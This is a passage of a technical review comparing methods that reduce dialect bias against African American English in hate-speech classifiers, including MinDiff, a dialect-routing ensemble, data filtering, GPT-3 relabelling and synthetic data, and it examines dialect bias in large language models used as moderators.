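| OC, α = 0.1 | 69.7% | 64.1 | 10.6% |
| SOC, α = 0.1 | 69.0% | 69.5 | 16.8% |
| SOC, α = 1 | 69.4% | 66.7 | 9.9% |

The stronger SOC penalty more than halved the false positives and lowered F1 by about one point. Deleting the words reduced false positives almost as much, but the resulting classifier missed more hate speech.

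Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, reran the code and got a lower F1 on Gab for every version. The weaker SOC penalty still cut wrong flags there from 29.5% to 25.4%. On posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, however, wrong flags rose from 8.1% to 9.1% with the stronger penalty, whereas Kennedy and colleagues had seen them fall from 7.7% to 4.6%. SOC also slows training. On the original hardware, one pass through the training data took 19 minutes instead of 5.

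None of the 25 words was a slur, and after the penalty the "-er" form of the N-word was still the most influential word in the Gab classifier. Halevy and colleagues applied the method to the N-word and the AAE construction in which "his ass" means "him", which is a harder problem. A group's name is not evidence of hate, so a classifier loses little by ignoring it. A slur can be evidence of hate depending on who posts it, and a short tweet may contain few other words that help the classifier tell.

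### Penalising differences between groups

MinDiff needs no list of words. It compares the scores that a classifier gives to harmless posts from two groups, and adds a penalty if they differ. Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, developed the version that Halevy and colleagues used. For dialect, the loss is

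loss = cross-entropy + λ × MMD(scores of harmless AAE posts, scores of harmless white-aligned posts)

MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two sets of scores are. It starts from the similarity of two scores a and b,

k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)² / l²)

which is 1 when they are equal and close to 0 when they are far apart. Prost and colleagues set l to 0.1. The MMD is the average similarity within the first group, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average across the groups.

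For example, two harmless AAE posts have toxicity scores of 0.6 and 0.7, and two harmless white-aligned posts have scores of 0.1 and 0.2. The average similarity within each pair, counting each score's similarity to itself, is 0.68. The average similarity across the pairs is almost zero, so the MMD is 1.37. If the AAE scores fell to 0.2 and 0.3, the MMD would be 0.49. If they matched the white-aligned scores exactly, it would be zero.

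But the penalty would also disappear if the white-aligned scores rose to 0.6 and 0.7, and only the cross-entropy loss discourages this. Halevy and colleagues found that when MinDiff brought the two groups' false positive rates closer, it made more mistakes on white-aligned tweets rather than fewer on AAE tweets.

MinDiff worked much better in Prost and colleagues' own tests. One test used census records of about 40,000 people to predict who earned more than $50,000. An ordinary network was 84.5% accurate, with a gap of 12 percentage points between men's and women's false positive rates. MinDiff cut the gap to less than one point while keeping accuracy above 83%. An earlier version, which penalised the correlation between score and group, could not get the gap below two points. In an unnamed commercial classifier at Google, the protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's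 with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD.

Prost and Beutel (2020), in *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework*, report that Google had used MinDiff in several content-moderation classifiers. They had first tried adversarial training, but it too often ruined the model. MinDiff requires group labels only during training, and only for some examples.

The Founta dataset contains only about 200 AAE tweets labelled non-toxic, so about one in seven random batches of 64 training tweets would include one. Engineers would have to draw these tweets separately and repeat them often, and the penalty would then depend on the model's scores for so few tweets.

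### Sending flagged posts to a second classifier

Halevy and colleagues' ensemble leaves the general classifier unchanged and adds a dialect estimator and an AAE classifier after it. Suppose the general BERT classifier gives "I saw his ass yesterday" an 81% probability of being toxic and flags it. The dialect estimator then gives the post a 72% probability of being AAE, which is above the researchers' 60% cut-off, so the post goes to the AAE classifier. That classifier gives it a 30% probability of being toxic. The ensemble uses this last score, so the post stays up.

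| General classifier | Dialect estimator | Second classifier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | Not used | Not used | Stays up |
| Toxic | Not AAE | Not used | Flagged |
| Toxic | AAE | Toxic | Flagged |
| Toxic | AAE | Not toxic | Stays up |

The ensemble's output differs from the general classifier's only in the last row, where the ensemble removes a flag from an AAE post. It can't add a flag, because posts that the general classifier doesn't flag, including abusive ones, never reach the second classifier. For a given general classifier, the ensemble therefore can't raise the FPR on AAE or lower the FNR.

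To build the second classifier, the researchers continued BERT's hidden-word training on unlabelled AAE tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' collection, then fine-tuned it on only the AAE tweets in the toxicity dataset. They hoped that a model trained on more of the dialect would classify AAE tweets more fairly, much as annotators judged them more fairly when given a hint about the author.

The advantage of training on AAE alone is that the classifier can't use the dialect to separate toxic tweets from harmless ones, because every example is in that dialect. But the labels are as skewed as before. The Founta training split has about 1,000 AAE tweets, and annotators labelled 84% of them toxic, which leaves only about 160 harmless examples to learn from. Without other evidence, the classifier's best guess for any AAE tweet is therefore "toxic".

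### Results on the Founta dataset

Halevy and colleagues trained each system ten times with different random seeds. The ± figures are standard deviations over the ten runs.

| | Accuracy | F1 | FPR, AAE | FNR, AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.943 | 0.896 | 0.229 ± 0.019 | 0.001 |
| BERT with OC penalty | 0.943 | 0.895 | 0.206 ± 0.031 | 0.006 |
| Ensemble | 0.943 | 0.896 | 0.183 ± 0.035 | 0.016 |
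| BERT with MinDiff | 0.824 | 0.429 | 0.082 ± 0.101 | 0.526 |

The ensemble had the lowest false positive rate on AAE of the three systems that worked. It did this without losing accuracy, although AAE tweets are too rare in this dataset to affect accuracy much.

The error ranges of the first three systems overlap, but averages over ten runs are more precise than single runs, and the difference between BERT and the ensemble is more than three times its standard error. Random seeds are therefore unlikely to explain that difference. The test set is a larger source of uncertainty because all ten runs used the same 17 harmless AAE tweets.

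The same split has 100 AAE tweets labelled toxic. On average, the ensemble wrongly flagged 0.8 fewer harmless tweets than BERT and failed to flag 1.5 more tweets labelled toxic. So about two-thirds of the flags it removed were on tweets that annotators had labelled toxic. Some of those labels are probably wrong, but the test can't show how many.

The ensemble also left most of the disparity. It flagged AAE tweets 3.24 times as often as white-aligned ones, about the same ratio as in the annotators' labels. A classifier that learned to identify toxic AAE from those labels would be expected to reproduce their disparity.

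Some of the measured improvement may not come from the second classifier. The ensemble never changes the result for a tweet that the estimator doesn't class as AAE, so the error rates for those tweets should match BERT's. But on the Davidson dataset, the FPR for white-aligned tweets was 10.8% for BERT and 12.1% for the ensemble. The researchers presumably trained the ensemble's general classifier separately from the BERT they compared it with. A better test would run the same general classifier with and without the extra steps.

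The OC penalty did not help consistently. On a combination of four toxicity datasets, it raised the false positive rate on African American English from 30.0% to 39.2%, while the ensemble lowered it to 27.7%. On a combined dataset labelled only for hate, the penalty cut F1 from 0.522 to 0.386.

MinDiff was unstable. Its F1 on the Founta dataset had a standard deviation of 0.453 across runs, larger than its mean. The figures are consistent with about half the runs flagging nothing and the rest working fairly well. If that is right, the working runs had an average F1 of about 0.86 and a false positive rate of about 16% on AAE, lower than the ensemble's. On the combined hate dataset, the error rates suggest that six runs flagged every tweet and four flagged none.

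MinDiff failed in this setup, but these results don't show that it can't work for dialect. Halevy and colleagues tried only three penalty strengths and acknowledge that the small number of examples in a group limits the method. Still, a platform that used it would have to check each trained model carefully, because a classifier that flags nothing has an FPR of zero.

### Seventeen disagreements

Halevy and colleagues hand-checked the 17 AAE tweets on which one run of the ensemble disagreed with the annotators, and judged six of the annotators' labels (35.3%) wrong. The tweets almost certainly come from the combined toxicity dataset, since the ensemble disagreed with annotators on only five AAE tweets per run in the Founta test set.

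In ten of the 17 cases, the ensemble did not flag a tweet labelled toxic. The researchers thought five of these tweets were harmless, could not decide about two, and agreed with the annotators on three. They consider the ensemble's measured benefit a lower bound, because the test counts a correct decision as an error when the label is wrong.

That is plausible for this run, but the 95% interval for the share of wrong labels runs from 17% to 59%. The share also covers only disputed tweets, because the researchers did not check tweets on which the ensemble and the annotators agreed, where both might be wrong. A stronger check would have AAE speakers label a random sample of tweets without seeing the ensemble's prediction or the annotators' label.

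The seven cases in which the ensemble flagged a tweet labelled non-toxic are more discouraging. The researchers thought one of these tweets was actually abusive. The other six, including one about "bad ass" children riding bikes, contained the N-word, a sexist insult or "ass". The second classifier had been trained on many AAE tweets before fine-tuning, but it still flagged some of the words the researchers most wanted it to interpret correctly.

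The dialect estimator made mistakes too. It classified a tweet about Muslim divorce law as AAE, probably because of spellings such as "dis" and "den". The general classifier had not flagged the tweet, so the mistake didn't affect the outcome.

### Whether to treat posts differently by dialect

The ensemble rechecks flagged AAE posts and can clear them, but it doesn't recheck other flagged posts. Since dialect is a proxy for race, some people will object that this treats users differently by race. MinDiff seems to avoid the objection because it uses dialect only in training and produces one classifier for everyone.

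Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that this difference can be superficial. If a classifier's other inputs reveal a person's group, it can learn to treat the groups differently without receiving the group as an input. In moderation, the input is the text, which is all the dialect estimator uses. A BERT trained with MinDiff could therefore learn to recognise AAE and apply a different standard to it, as the ensemble does explicitly.

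Using group membership only in training can also make a classifier less fair within a group. Lipton and colleagues simulated a company that had hired people based on work experience, which averaged about 5 years for women and 11 for men. A method that used sex only in training produced nearly equal hiring rates by giving weight to hair length. It helped some long-haired men and rejected some short-haired women whom the ordinary classifier would have hired. A moderation classifier might similarly become more lenient towards posts containing "finna", which would not help Black authors who don't use such words.

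They also prove that, among rules with equal false positive rates, the most accurate one sets a separate threshold for each group. An obvious comparison for the ensemble is therefore the general BERT with a higher threshold for AAE posts. Halevy and colleagues did not include it, so their results can't show whether the second classifier is better at telling hateful AAE posts from harmless ones or simply flags fewer of them.

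The objection is weaker if the dialect classifier separates abuse from friendly talk more accurately. It would then resemble a platform sending Spanish posts to Spanish-speaking moderators, which doesn't favour Spanish speakers because the moderators apply the same rules with a better understanding of the text. A classifier that just flags less would give AAE speakers more protection from wrongful removal but give the people they write to less protection from abuse. The ensemble looks more like this second kind on the combined hate dataset, where the share of hateful AAE tweets that the system caught fell from 48% to 21%.

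Black users would suffer some of that harm. Harris and colleagues point out that Black women, Black disabled people and Black LGBT people also face harassment from within the Black community, and that people who are not Black increasingly copy AAE online, often incorrectly. The estimator can't tell these imitators from Black writers, so a hostile one could get a post checked by the second classifier by imitating the dialect. When the second classifier clears a post that the general one flagged, a safer design would send it to a human moderator who knows AAE instead of leaving it up automatically. Judging by the difference between BERT's flags and the ensemble's, only two or three of the roughly 9,000 tweets in the Founta test set would go to a moderator this way.

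Privacy is another difficulty. Prost and Beutel explain that Google often can't apply different thresholds to different groups of users, because privacy policies restrict the use of demographic data and many users never supply it. The ensemble doesn't need this data because it predicts the dialect from each post. But if a platform stored those predictions, it would have a list of users who probably write in AAE, and many of them might not want that.

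### Later dialect-aware models

Okpala and colleagues also fine-tuned AAEBERT, their encoder with extra pretraining on AAE tweets, as a standalone hate-speech classifier. On the Davidson dataset, it scored slightly lower than ordinary BERT on precision, recall and F1. Lower scores aren't necessarily bad here, given how skewed the labels are. But they tested only their other three encoders for dialect bias, so it is unclear whether pretraining on AAE reduces the bias by itself.

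More recently, Dorn and colleagues tested Latimer, an emotion-detection model whose fine-tuning takes dialect into account, on tweets with many or few AAE features. It reduced the disparity in false positives by 6 points for disgust and 2 points for anger, without adding many errors on tweets with little dialect. These gains are small compared with the disparity in another emotion model, SpanEmo, which had a false positive rate of 25% on tweets with few AAE features and 60% on tweets with many. But Latimer handles both kinds of tweet, so users don't have to decide which posts count as AAE before using it.

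## Bias-only models, data filtering and relabelling

The methods described so far train on the annotators' uncorrected labels, so a harmless tweet labelled toxic still teaches the classifier to treat similar tweets as toxic. Zhou and colleagues compared another such method with two ways of changing the dataset: removing tweets that are suspiciously easy to classify, and correcting labels. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a larger model related to BERT, on the Founta dataset without its spam, which left 32,000 toxic and 54,000 non-toxic tweets. They used the dialect estimator to infer each tweet's dialect.

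### Training beside a bias-only model

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, proposed a method called Learned-Mixin for datasets with a known shortcut. Engineers first train a small model that sees only the shortcut. In Zhou and colleagues' dialect version, this bias-only model receives the estimator's four dialect probabilities and none of the tweet's words. The main model then trains beside it, and the loss depends on their combined prediction:

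combined probabilities = softmax(log p + g × log b)

Here p is the main model's class probabilities, b is the bias-only model's, and g is a weight of zero or more that the main model learns to set for each tweet. After training, the engineers use only the main model.

Suppose annotators labelled 80 of 100 AAE tweets toxic, so the bias-only model gives each tweet an 80% probability of being toxic. The main model starts at 50%. With g at 1, the combined probability is 80%. Each tweet labelled toxic pushes the main model's score up by only 0.2, because the bias-only model already accounts for most of the label, while each tweet labelled harmless pushes it down by 0.8. The pushes total 16 in each direction, so the main model stays at 50% and does not learn to associate the dialect with toxicity.

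The method includes the weight g because a shortcut may work on some examples and not on others. In a synthetic test, Clark and colleagues found that a main model trained with g fixed at 1 learned to cancel out the bias-only model. It assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the class the shortcut indicated, whereas an unbiased model would have assigned one third. With a learned g, the average was 34.5%.

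But the main model can also set g to zero and absorb the shortcut itself. To discourage this, engineers can add a penalty to the loss:

penalty = α × H(softmax(g × log b))

H is entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are equal, as they are when g is zero. Clark and colleagues had no separate data for tuning the penalty's strength, so they tuned it on the test set, which they acknowledge weakens the results for that version.

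A bias-only model can remove only the pattern it was built to capture. If 50 of the 100 AAE tweets contain a swear word and annotators labelled all 50 toxic, the dialect-only model still gives each of them an 80% probability of being toxic. Each of those tweets pushes the main model's score up by 0.2 and none pushes it down, so the main model learns that the swear word is toxic, whether or not the labels are right.

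Zhou and colleagues also trained a version whose bias-only model counts swear words. Ordinary RoBERTa flagged 64.7% of the harmless tweets that contained a swear word, and this version flagged 43.7%, but F1 also fell from 92.3 to 85.6. When they added the bias-only model back for testing, accuracy returned to about 94%, so the main model had trained properly and lacked only information it needed to match the labels.

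### Leaving out easy tweets

Learned-Mixin requires engineers to name the shortcut in advance, but filtering methods don't. They are based on the assumption that a tweet probably contains a shortcut if a very simple classifier can predict its label.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe a filter called AFLite, which works as follows:

1. Fine-tune an encoder on a small part of the data, set that part aside, and use the encoder to turn every other example into a vector.
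2. Split the vectors at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one portion and have it predict the labels of the rest.
3. Give each example a predictability score, the share of these predictions that match its label.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, and repeat until the dataset is small enough or no score exceeds a chosen threshold.

If the simple classifiers match a tweet's label in 58 of 60 attempts, the tweet scores 0.97 and AFLite removes it early. This is useful when the tweet is harmless AAE with a toxic label that the classifiers predicted from the dialect. But the label of a plain insult is just as predictable, and AFLite does not distinguish between the two.

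Le Bras and colleagues tested the filter on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other. Filtering cut the dataset from 550,000 pairs to 182,000. On one set of trick questions, a model trained on the filtered pairs scored 46.3%, compared with 28.2% for a model trained on all of them.

DataMaps, from Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, uses the main classifier itself to find easy examples. The software records the probability that the classifier gives to the annotators' label after each of E passes through the training data, and calculates two numbers:

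confidence = average of p(label) over the E passes

variability = √(average of (p(label) − confidence)² over the E passes)

A tweet whose label gets probabilities of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99 over three passes is easy, because its confidence is high and its variability is low. A tweet with probabilities of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.05 is hard, because the classifier keeps predicting a different label. A tweet with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 is ambiguous, with a confidence of 0.5 and a variability of 0.24.

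Swayamdipta and colleagues found that hard examples often have wrong labels. They flipped 1% of the labels in a commonsense-reasoning dataset, retrained the classifier, and saw its confidence in the flipped labels fall. They then trained a detector on these confidence scores and ran it on the original labels. Of the examples it flagged, 67% were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others.

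The same detector probably wouldn't find harmless AAE tweets that annotators labelled toxic. Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of only a small share of the easy examples, so most similar examples still had correct labels, which contradicted the flipped ones. But if annotators consistently mislabel a dialect, the classifier learns to predict the wrong labels, and the mislabelled tweets end up among the easy examples. The hard examples would then include AAE tweets that annotators correctly labelled harmless.

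Training on the hard tweets could therefore help reduce dialect bias, even though isolated labelling mistakes are also concentrated among them. Zhou and colleagues took the hardest half of the Founta tweets and cut it to a third of the original dataset's size, keeping the original share of toxic tweets. This lowered the correlation between AAE and toxic labels from 0.41 to 0.29. The correlation was 0.53 among the easiest tweets.

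The same filters backfired on the Davidson dataset, where 99.7% of the easiest half was toxic and selecting the hardest half raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.44.

### Relabelling by translation

In their third approach, Zhou and colleagues assume that a tweet should have the same label in AAE and in white-aligned English. If annotators called an AAE tweet toxic but its white-aligned version seems harmless, they may have been reacting to the dialect.

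The researchers generated the second version with GPT-3, an early large language model. Their prompt contained four example translations from the linguist Arthur Spears, followed by the tweet. One example turns "I saw his ass yesterday" into "I saw him yesterday". They then ran the translation through two classifiers, one trained on the original Founta tweets and the other on translated ones. If either classified it as non-toxic, they relabelled the tweet as non-toxic.

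GPT-3 translated a tweet asking people to retweet "if you f*** with this" as a request to retweet "if you like this", and the tweet's label changed. GPT-3 kept a swear word when it translated another tweet, "oh f***ing hell take a day off man", so that tweet kept its toxic label. The second tweet seems no more abusive than the first, so whether a label changes can depend on which words GPT-3 replaces.

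The procedure changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE training tweets (12%) to non-toxic. It could not change non-toxic labels to toxic, so abuse that annotators had missed stayed labelled as non-toxic. Three of the researchers read 50 of the relabelled tweets and agreed with 84% of the changes on average.

### Results by dialect and by race

The table shows results on two test sets. F1 and the false positive rate (FPR) are for Founta tweets with the original labels. The last three columns show what share of each group's tweets the classifier flagged in a set of 12,000 tweets by people who had stated their race in a survey.

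| Training method | F1 | FPR, AAE | African American authors | White authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.33 | 16.84% | 12.61% | 7.24% | 1.74 |
| Learned-Mixin, dialect | 92.26 | 16.07% | 12.55% | 7.50% | 1.67 |
| Random third of the data | 92.18 | 16.67% | 13.24% | 8.28% | 1.60 |
| AFLite | 91.94 | 16.84% | 11.64% | 7.32% | 1.59 |
| DataMaps-Ambiguous | 92.45 | 15.99% | 12.17% | 6.75% | 1.80 |
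| DataMaps-Hard | 92.61 | 13.71% | 11.67% | 6.36% | 1.84 |
| Relabelling | 91.64 | 12.69% | 10.60% | 6.93% | 1.53 |

Relabelling gave the lowest false-positive rate (FPR) on AAE tweets. DataMaps-Hard came close using only a third of the data, and it had the highest F1 in the table. Learned-Mixin barely helped. All the published FPRs match whole numbers of errors if the test set contains 394 harmless AAE tweets. On that assumption, ordinary fine-tuning wrongly flagged about 66 of them per run, Learned-Mixin 63, DataMaps-Hard 54 and relabelling 50.

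That sample is much larger than the 13 or 17 tweets in Halevy and colleagues' tests, though this is because it uses a looser definition of AAE. The sample is still tiny for tweets containing slurs or other possibly offensive names for minority groups. Ordinary RoBERTa's FPR on these tweets was 85.7%, but the published rates are consistent with a total of only 14 harmless tweets.

DataMaps-Hard had the second-best result by dialect but a worse ratio by race than ordinary fine-tuning. Training on the easiest tweets was the only method with a higher ratio, at 1.94. DataMaps-Hard flagged fewer tweets by both groups, so the gap between them hardly changed. The FPR on AAE can't show this, because it also falls when a classifier flags fewer tweets from every group. Zhou and colleagues don't report an FPR for white-aligned tweets, which would have shown whether the gap between the dialects narrowed.

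The two tests also cover different tweets. Many tweets by African American authors contain no AAE, so a method that corrects only the treatment of AAE can't change how a classifier scores them. Some of the flagged tweets in the survey sample must be real abuse, and a good method should leave those flags in place. If African American authors in the sample swore more often, a classifier that overreacts to swearing would still flag their tweets more often. DataMaps-Hard wrongly flagged 62% of harmless tweets with swear words, almost as many as ordinary RoBERTa.

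Relabelling narrowed the racial gap from 5.4 points to 3.7. It cut flags on African American authors' tweets by 2.0 points and on white authors' tweets by 0.3, as one would hope from a method that specifically corrects labels on AAE tweets.

The ratios are easy to overinterpret, though. Training on a random third of the data is not a debiasing method, and it left the FPR on AAE almost unchanged, yet it gave a ratio of 1.60, better than Learned-Mixin's and not much worse than relabelling's. Random variation could explain this. African Americans were 9% of the survey's participants. If they also wrote 9% of the sampled tweets, their flag rate is based on about 1,100 tweets and has a margin of error of roughly two percentage points either way. Comparisons between classifiers are somewhat more precise because they were all run on the same tweets.

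### Whether relabelling beats debiasing

Zhou and colleagues conclude that debiasing a classifier trained on biased data is less effective than relabelling the data. The best argument for this is that correcting the 954 labels, only about 1% of the dataset, reduced wrong flags on AAE by a quarter, while Learned-Mixin reduced them by a twentieth on the same tweets.

The 0.7-point loss in F1 is weak evidence against relabelling, because the test labels presumably contain the same mistakes. If 12% of the toxic labels on AAE test tweets are wrong, a classifier that judged all of those tweets correctly would lose about two points of F1.

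Still, the margin over the best filter was four tweets out of 394. Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, also came close without touching the labels. Their system, InvRat, has a network that selects which words of a tweet to pass on. Two classifiers then predict the label from those words, but only one of them is also given the tweet's dialect. The loss for the selecting network includes

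λ × max(0, loss without dialect − loss with dialect)

so it pays a penalty whenever knowing the dialect helps. It can avoid the penalty by hiding words that annotators judged differently in the two dialects.

InvRat cut the FPR on AAE from 16.9% to 14.0% (about 55 of the 394 tweets), while F1 fell from 91.7 to 91.0. The comparison with Zhou and colleagues' results isn't exact, because Chuang and colleagues used a smaller version of RoBERTa. They also chose the version of the classifier saved during training that had the lowest FPR on validation data, among those with a good enough F1. They acknowledge that relabelling did better on AAE and suggest combining it with InvRat, which seems sensible.

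They also tried deleting every word on Zhou and colleagues' list of swear words, slurs and group names before training and testing. The FPR on AAE rose from 16.9% to 18.7%. This suggests that the listed words were not the only cause of the bias, and that without them the classifier relied more on other features of the dialect.

The relabelling experiment lacks an important control, which is to change 954 randomly chosen toxic AAE labels to non-toxic. This would also teach a classifier to flag less AAE. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the benefit came from choosing the right tweets and how much from having fewer toxic labels on the dialect. A false negative rate for AAE would also help, since a classifier that missed more abuse would also have a lower false positive rate.

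The check on 50 tweets is only partly reassuring. If we treat the 84% as 42 correct changes out of 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from 71% to 92%, so between about 80 and 270 of the 954 changes could be wrong. The researchers did the check themselves and looked only at labels that had changed. The 7,306 toxic AAE labels that stayed the same may include many more mistakes.

The premise that a translation preserves a tweet's toxicity matters most for words that can be either friendly or insulting, but it is also weakest there. GPT-3 translated the "-a" form of the N-word as "guy" in one tweet, and it learned from the prompt to use "bro" in another context. That is a fair translation if the author was being friendly, but if an outsider meant the word as an insult, the translation removes the insult and the classifier then labels the tweet non-toxic. Zhou and colleagues concede that the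 premise fails when a translation swaps one group's name for another's. They warn against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen few varieties of AAE and sometimes produces toxic text.

They tested relabelling on only one dataset, and it might not work on the Davidson data. The classifiers that label the translations are trained on the same dataset that is being relabelled, and annotators marked 80% of even the non-AAE tweets in the Davidson data as toxic. Classifiers trained on those labels would probably classify most translations as toxic too, so few labels would change.

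### Correcting labels with newer models

A simpler method skips the translation and uses a language model to assign the label. *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Okpala and Cheng, 2025) used models including GPT-4 and Llama 3 to label seven hate-speech datasets, then trained ordinary classifiers on those labels. The classifiers still put tweets in African American English (AAE) in the toxic classes more often than tweets in standard English, and had a higher false positive rate on AAE.

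Okpala and Cheng also found that the language models labelled AAE tweets as toxic more often when told about the dialect. Telling human annotators about the dialect had the opposite effect in Sap and colleagues' priming experiment. Replacing all the labels with a language model's could therefore swap one source of dialect bias for another.

Better translations would fix a different part of the problem. In 2021, Zhou and colleagues recommended using pairs written by people, and pointed to a set in which crowdworkers rewrote AAE tweets in standard English. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* trains models to score traits such as politeness equally in both dialects, using 2,019 of these pairs. The target for each pair is the model's own score for the standard English version.

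This narrowed the gap for some traits when the model was given one tweet at a time, but not consistently when it compared the two versions directly. The method also assumes that the standard English score is right. For toxicity, that score would be a reasonable target for harmless tweets but a risky one for insults softened in translation.

In its tests of dialect bias, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* guards against translations that drift from the original by counting only pairs that annotators found natural and on which the model's prediction stays stable. Engineers could add a similar safeguard to relabelling by translating a tweet into white-aligned English and back into AAE, then changing its label only if the classifier scores the returned tweet about the same as the original. If the score drops, the translation has probably lost something important.

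### Adding synthetic AAE

Relabelling can't supply the ordinary AAE tweets that a keyword search missed, but translation into AAE could in principle. Harmless tweets in white-aligned English are plentiful, so engineers could translate thousands of them, keep the non-toxic labels, and add the translations to the training data. As in the toy example with "finna", this would weaken the link between dialect words and toxicity. It is also safer than translating out of AAE, as Zhou and colleagues did, because a harmless tweet contains no abuse for the translation to lose.

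There are two main ways to produce the text. Multi-VALUE applies grammatical rules from a linguists' database covering 235 features in 51 varieties of English. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) recommends tools of this kind because they have a linguistic basis and speakers of several dialects, including AAE, have checked the grammar of the output. *EnDive* (2025) instead prompts GPT-4o to rewrite the text using three example translations for each dialect, much as Zhou and colleagues did with GPT-3.

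Neither kind of text is the same as AAE written by its speakers. FuzzE estimates a classifier's bias from automatically generated AAE, and its estimates correlate only moderately with those from real AAE. Grammatical rules would add "finna" or a double negative to a tweet, but not the friendly uses of swear words or the N-word found in the harmless posts that classifiers most often get wrong. A model trained on such text might stop penalising AAE grammar but still flag these words.

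The closest recent test on hate speech concerns the groups that posts discuss, not dialect. In *On the Impact of Hate Speech Synthetic Data on Model Fairness* (2025), Casula and Tonelli added up to 30,000 synthetic posts to 1,000 posts from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. On posts about race, F1 for the hateful class was 0.696 without additions. Adding posts written by language models raised it to 0.768 at best. But randomly swapping, inserting and deleting words in the original posts raised it to 0.771, and just repeating the originals raised it to 0.740.

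These results suggest that much of the gain came from longer training and small variations rather than from new content in the generated posts. A study of synthetic AAE would need the same simple comparisons before attributing any gain to the dialect.

Casula and Tonelli also kept a synthetic post only if a classifier trained on the original 1,000 predicted its intended label. This is a common way to remove bad examples, but it would be a serious mistake with AAE. A biased classifier would label harmless synthetic posts as toxic, so the filter would remove the posts that the training data lacks. People who know the dialect would have to do the filtering.

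Adding only harmless AAE could teach a classifier to treat the dialect as a sign of safety. The dataset would therefore need abusive AAE too, which language models tend to avoid writing. *Not Safe for All* aimed for 200 unsafe image prompts in each of 14 categories, translated into five dialects, but ended up with 2,216 prompts instead of 2,800, partly because some categories were small and partly because the translating model refused some sexual and violent prompts. *ToxiGAN* (2026) warns that even loosely moderated models may drift towards politeness when asked for toxic text. Its method steers the generated text towards toxicity and produced examples about as toxic as real ones or more so.

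Poor synthetic pairs can also make a classifier less consistent. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) added altered copies of Dutch posts to the training data. F1 and the differences between groups generally improved slightly, but the classifier's scores for toxic posts varied more between versions of the same post. Unrealistic copies may have added noise, according to the study.

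## Dialect bias in large language models that judge text

A large language model can classify posts itself, as well as translate or relabel tweets for a smaller classifier. An engineer prompts it with a moderation policy and a post, and asks whether the post breaks the policy. This requires no hate-speech dataset, so the model can avoid the skew in the Davidson and Founta labels. But it has already learned associations with African American English (AAE) from its general training.

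### Detectors, labellers and reward models

The detector ShieldGemma scores "Yes" and "No" as answers to whether a post breaks its policy, and softmax turns the two scores into a probability of a violation. The usual threshold for flagging a post is 0.5. Dialect bias can come from the model's pretraining or from the policy. ShieldGemma's hate-speech policy mentions racial slurs, which may make a friendly use of the N-word look like a violation. If developers fine-tune the model on labelled posts, it can also learn the annotators' bias, as BERT does.

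Toxicity filters may contribute to the pretraining problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites evidence that automated quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of AAE from pretraining text. The dialect makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major collections. A filter that misclassifies AAE therefore leaves the next model with fewer examples of the dialect's ordinary use.

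Engineers use a labelling model to label thousands of posts, then train a smaller, cheaper classifier on those labelled posts. The classifier can repeat the labelling model's mistakes on every post it checks.

A reward model scores another language model's answers during training, and that model learns to produce answers with high scores. Reward models can therefore affect moderation indirectly. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers that treat AAE as rude, the model in training may learn that attitude, and a platform may later use it as a moderator.

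### Negative traits without any mention of race

The best-known evidence of such associations is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, which Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues published in Nature in 2024. They gave language models tweets in AAE and white-aligned English and compared how likely each model was to describe the author with a given adjective. The measure was the average over tweets of

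ln(P(adjective | AAE tweet) / P(adjective | white-aligned tweet))

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.2% after an AAE tweet and 0.1% after its white-aligned equivalent, the log ratio for that pair is ln 2, or about 0.69. A log ratio of zero means the word is equally probable after both tweets.

The models associated AAE with adjectives such as "dirty" and "lazy", although the prompts never mentioned race. When a prompt did mention African Americans, the models described them more positively. This contrast was especially strong in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Increasing a model's size didn't solve the problem either.

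Newer models still show dialect bias. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate AAE tweets and their white-aligned versions on twelve traits. All three gave the white-aligned versions higher average scores for traits such as politeness and lower ones for traits such as rudeness. The gap for being articulate was medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences) between 0.59 and 0.69.

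When DeepSeek-V3 rated both versions of a tweet together, its dialect effects grew by an average of 52%. Some other Llama versions had smaller effects here than Llama 3.1 8B, so the increase may not hold across models. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) also found dialect bias against AAE and two Nigerian varieties in housing-related judgments.

These studies concern judgments of people or writing style. A model that considers an author inarticulate won't necessarily call the author's post hateful.

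### Tests on toxicity and slurs

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* provides more direct evidence. Its author, Petter Törnberg, took 20 short messages expressing confrontation or frustration and made an AAE version of each, using nine documented features such as habitual "be" and double negatives. Nineteen models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each message as toxic or not.

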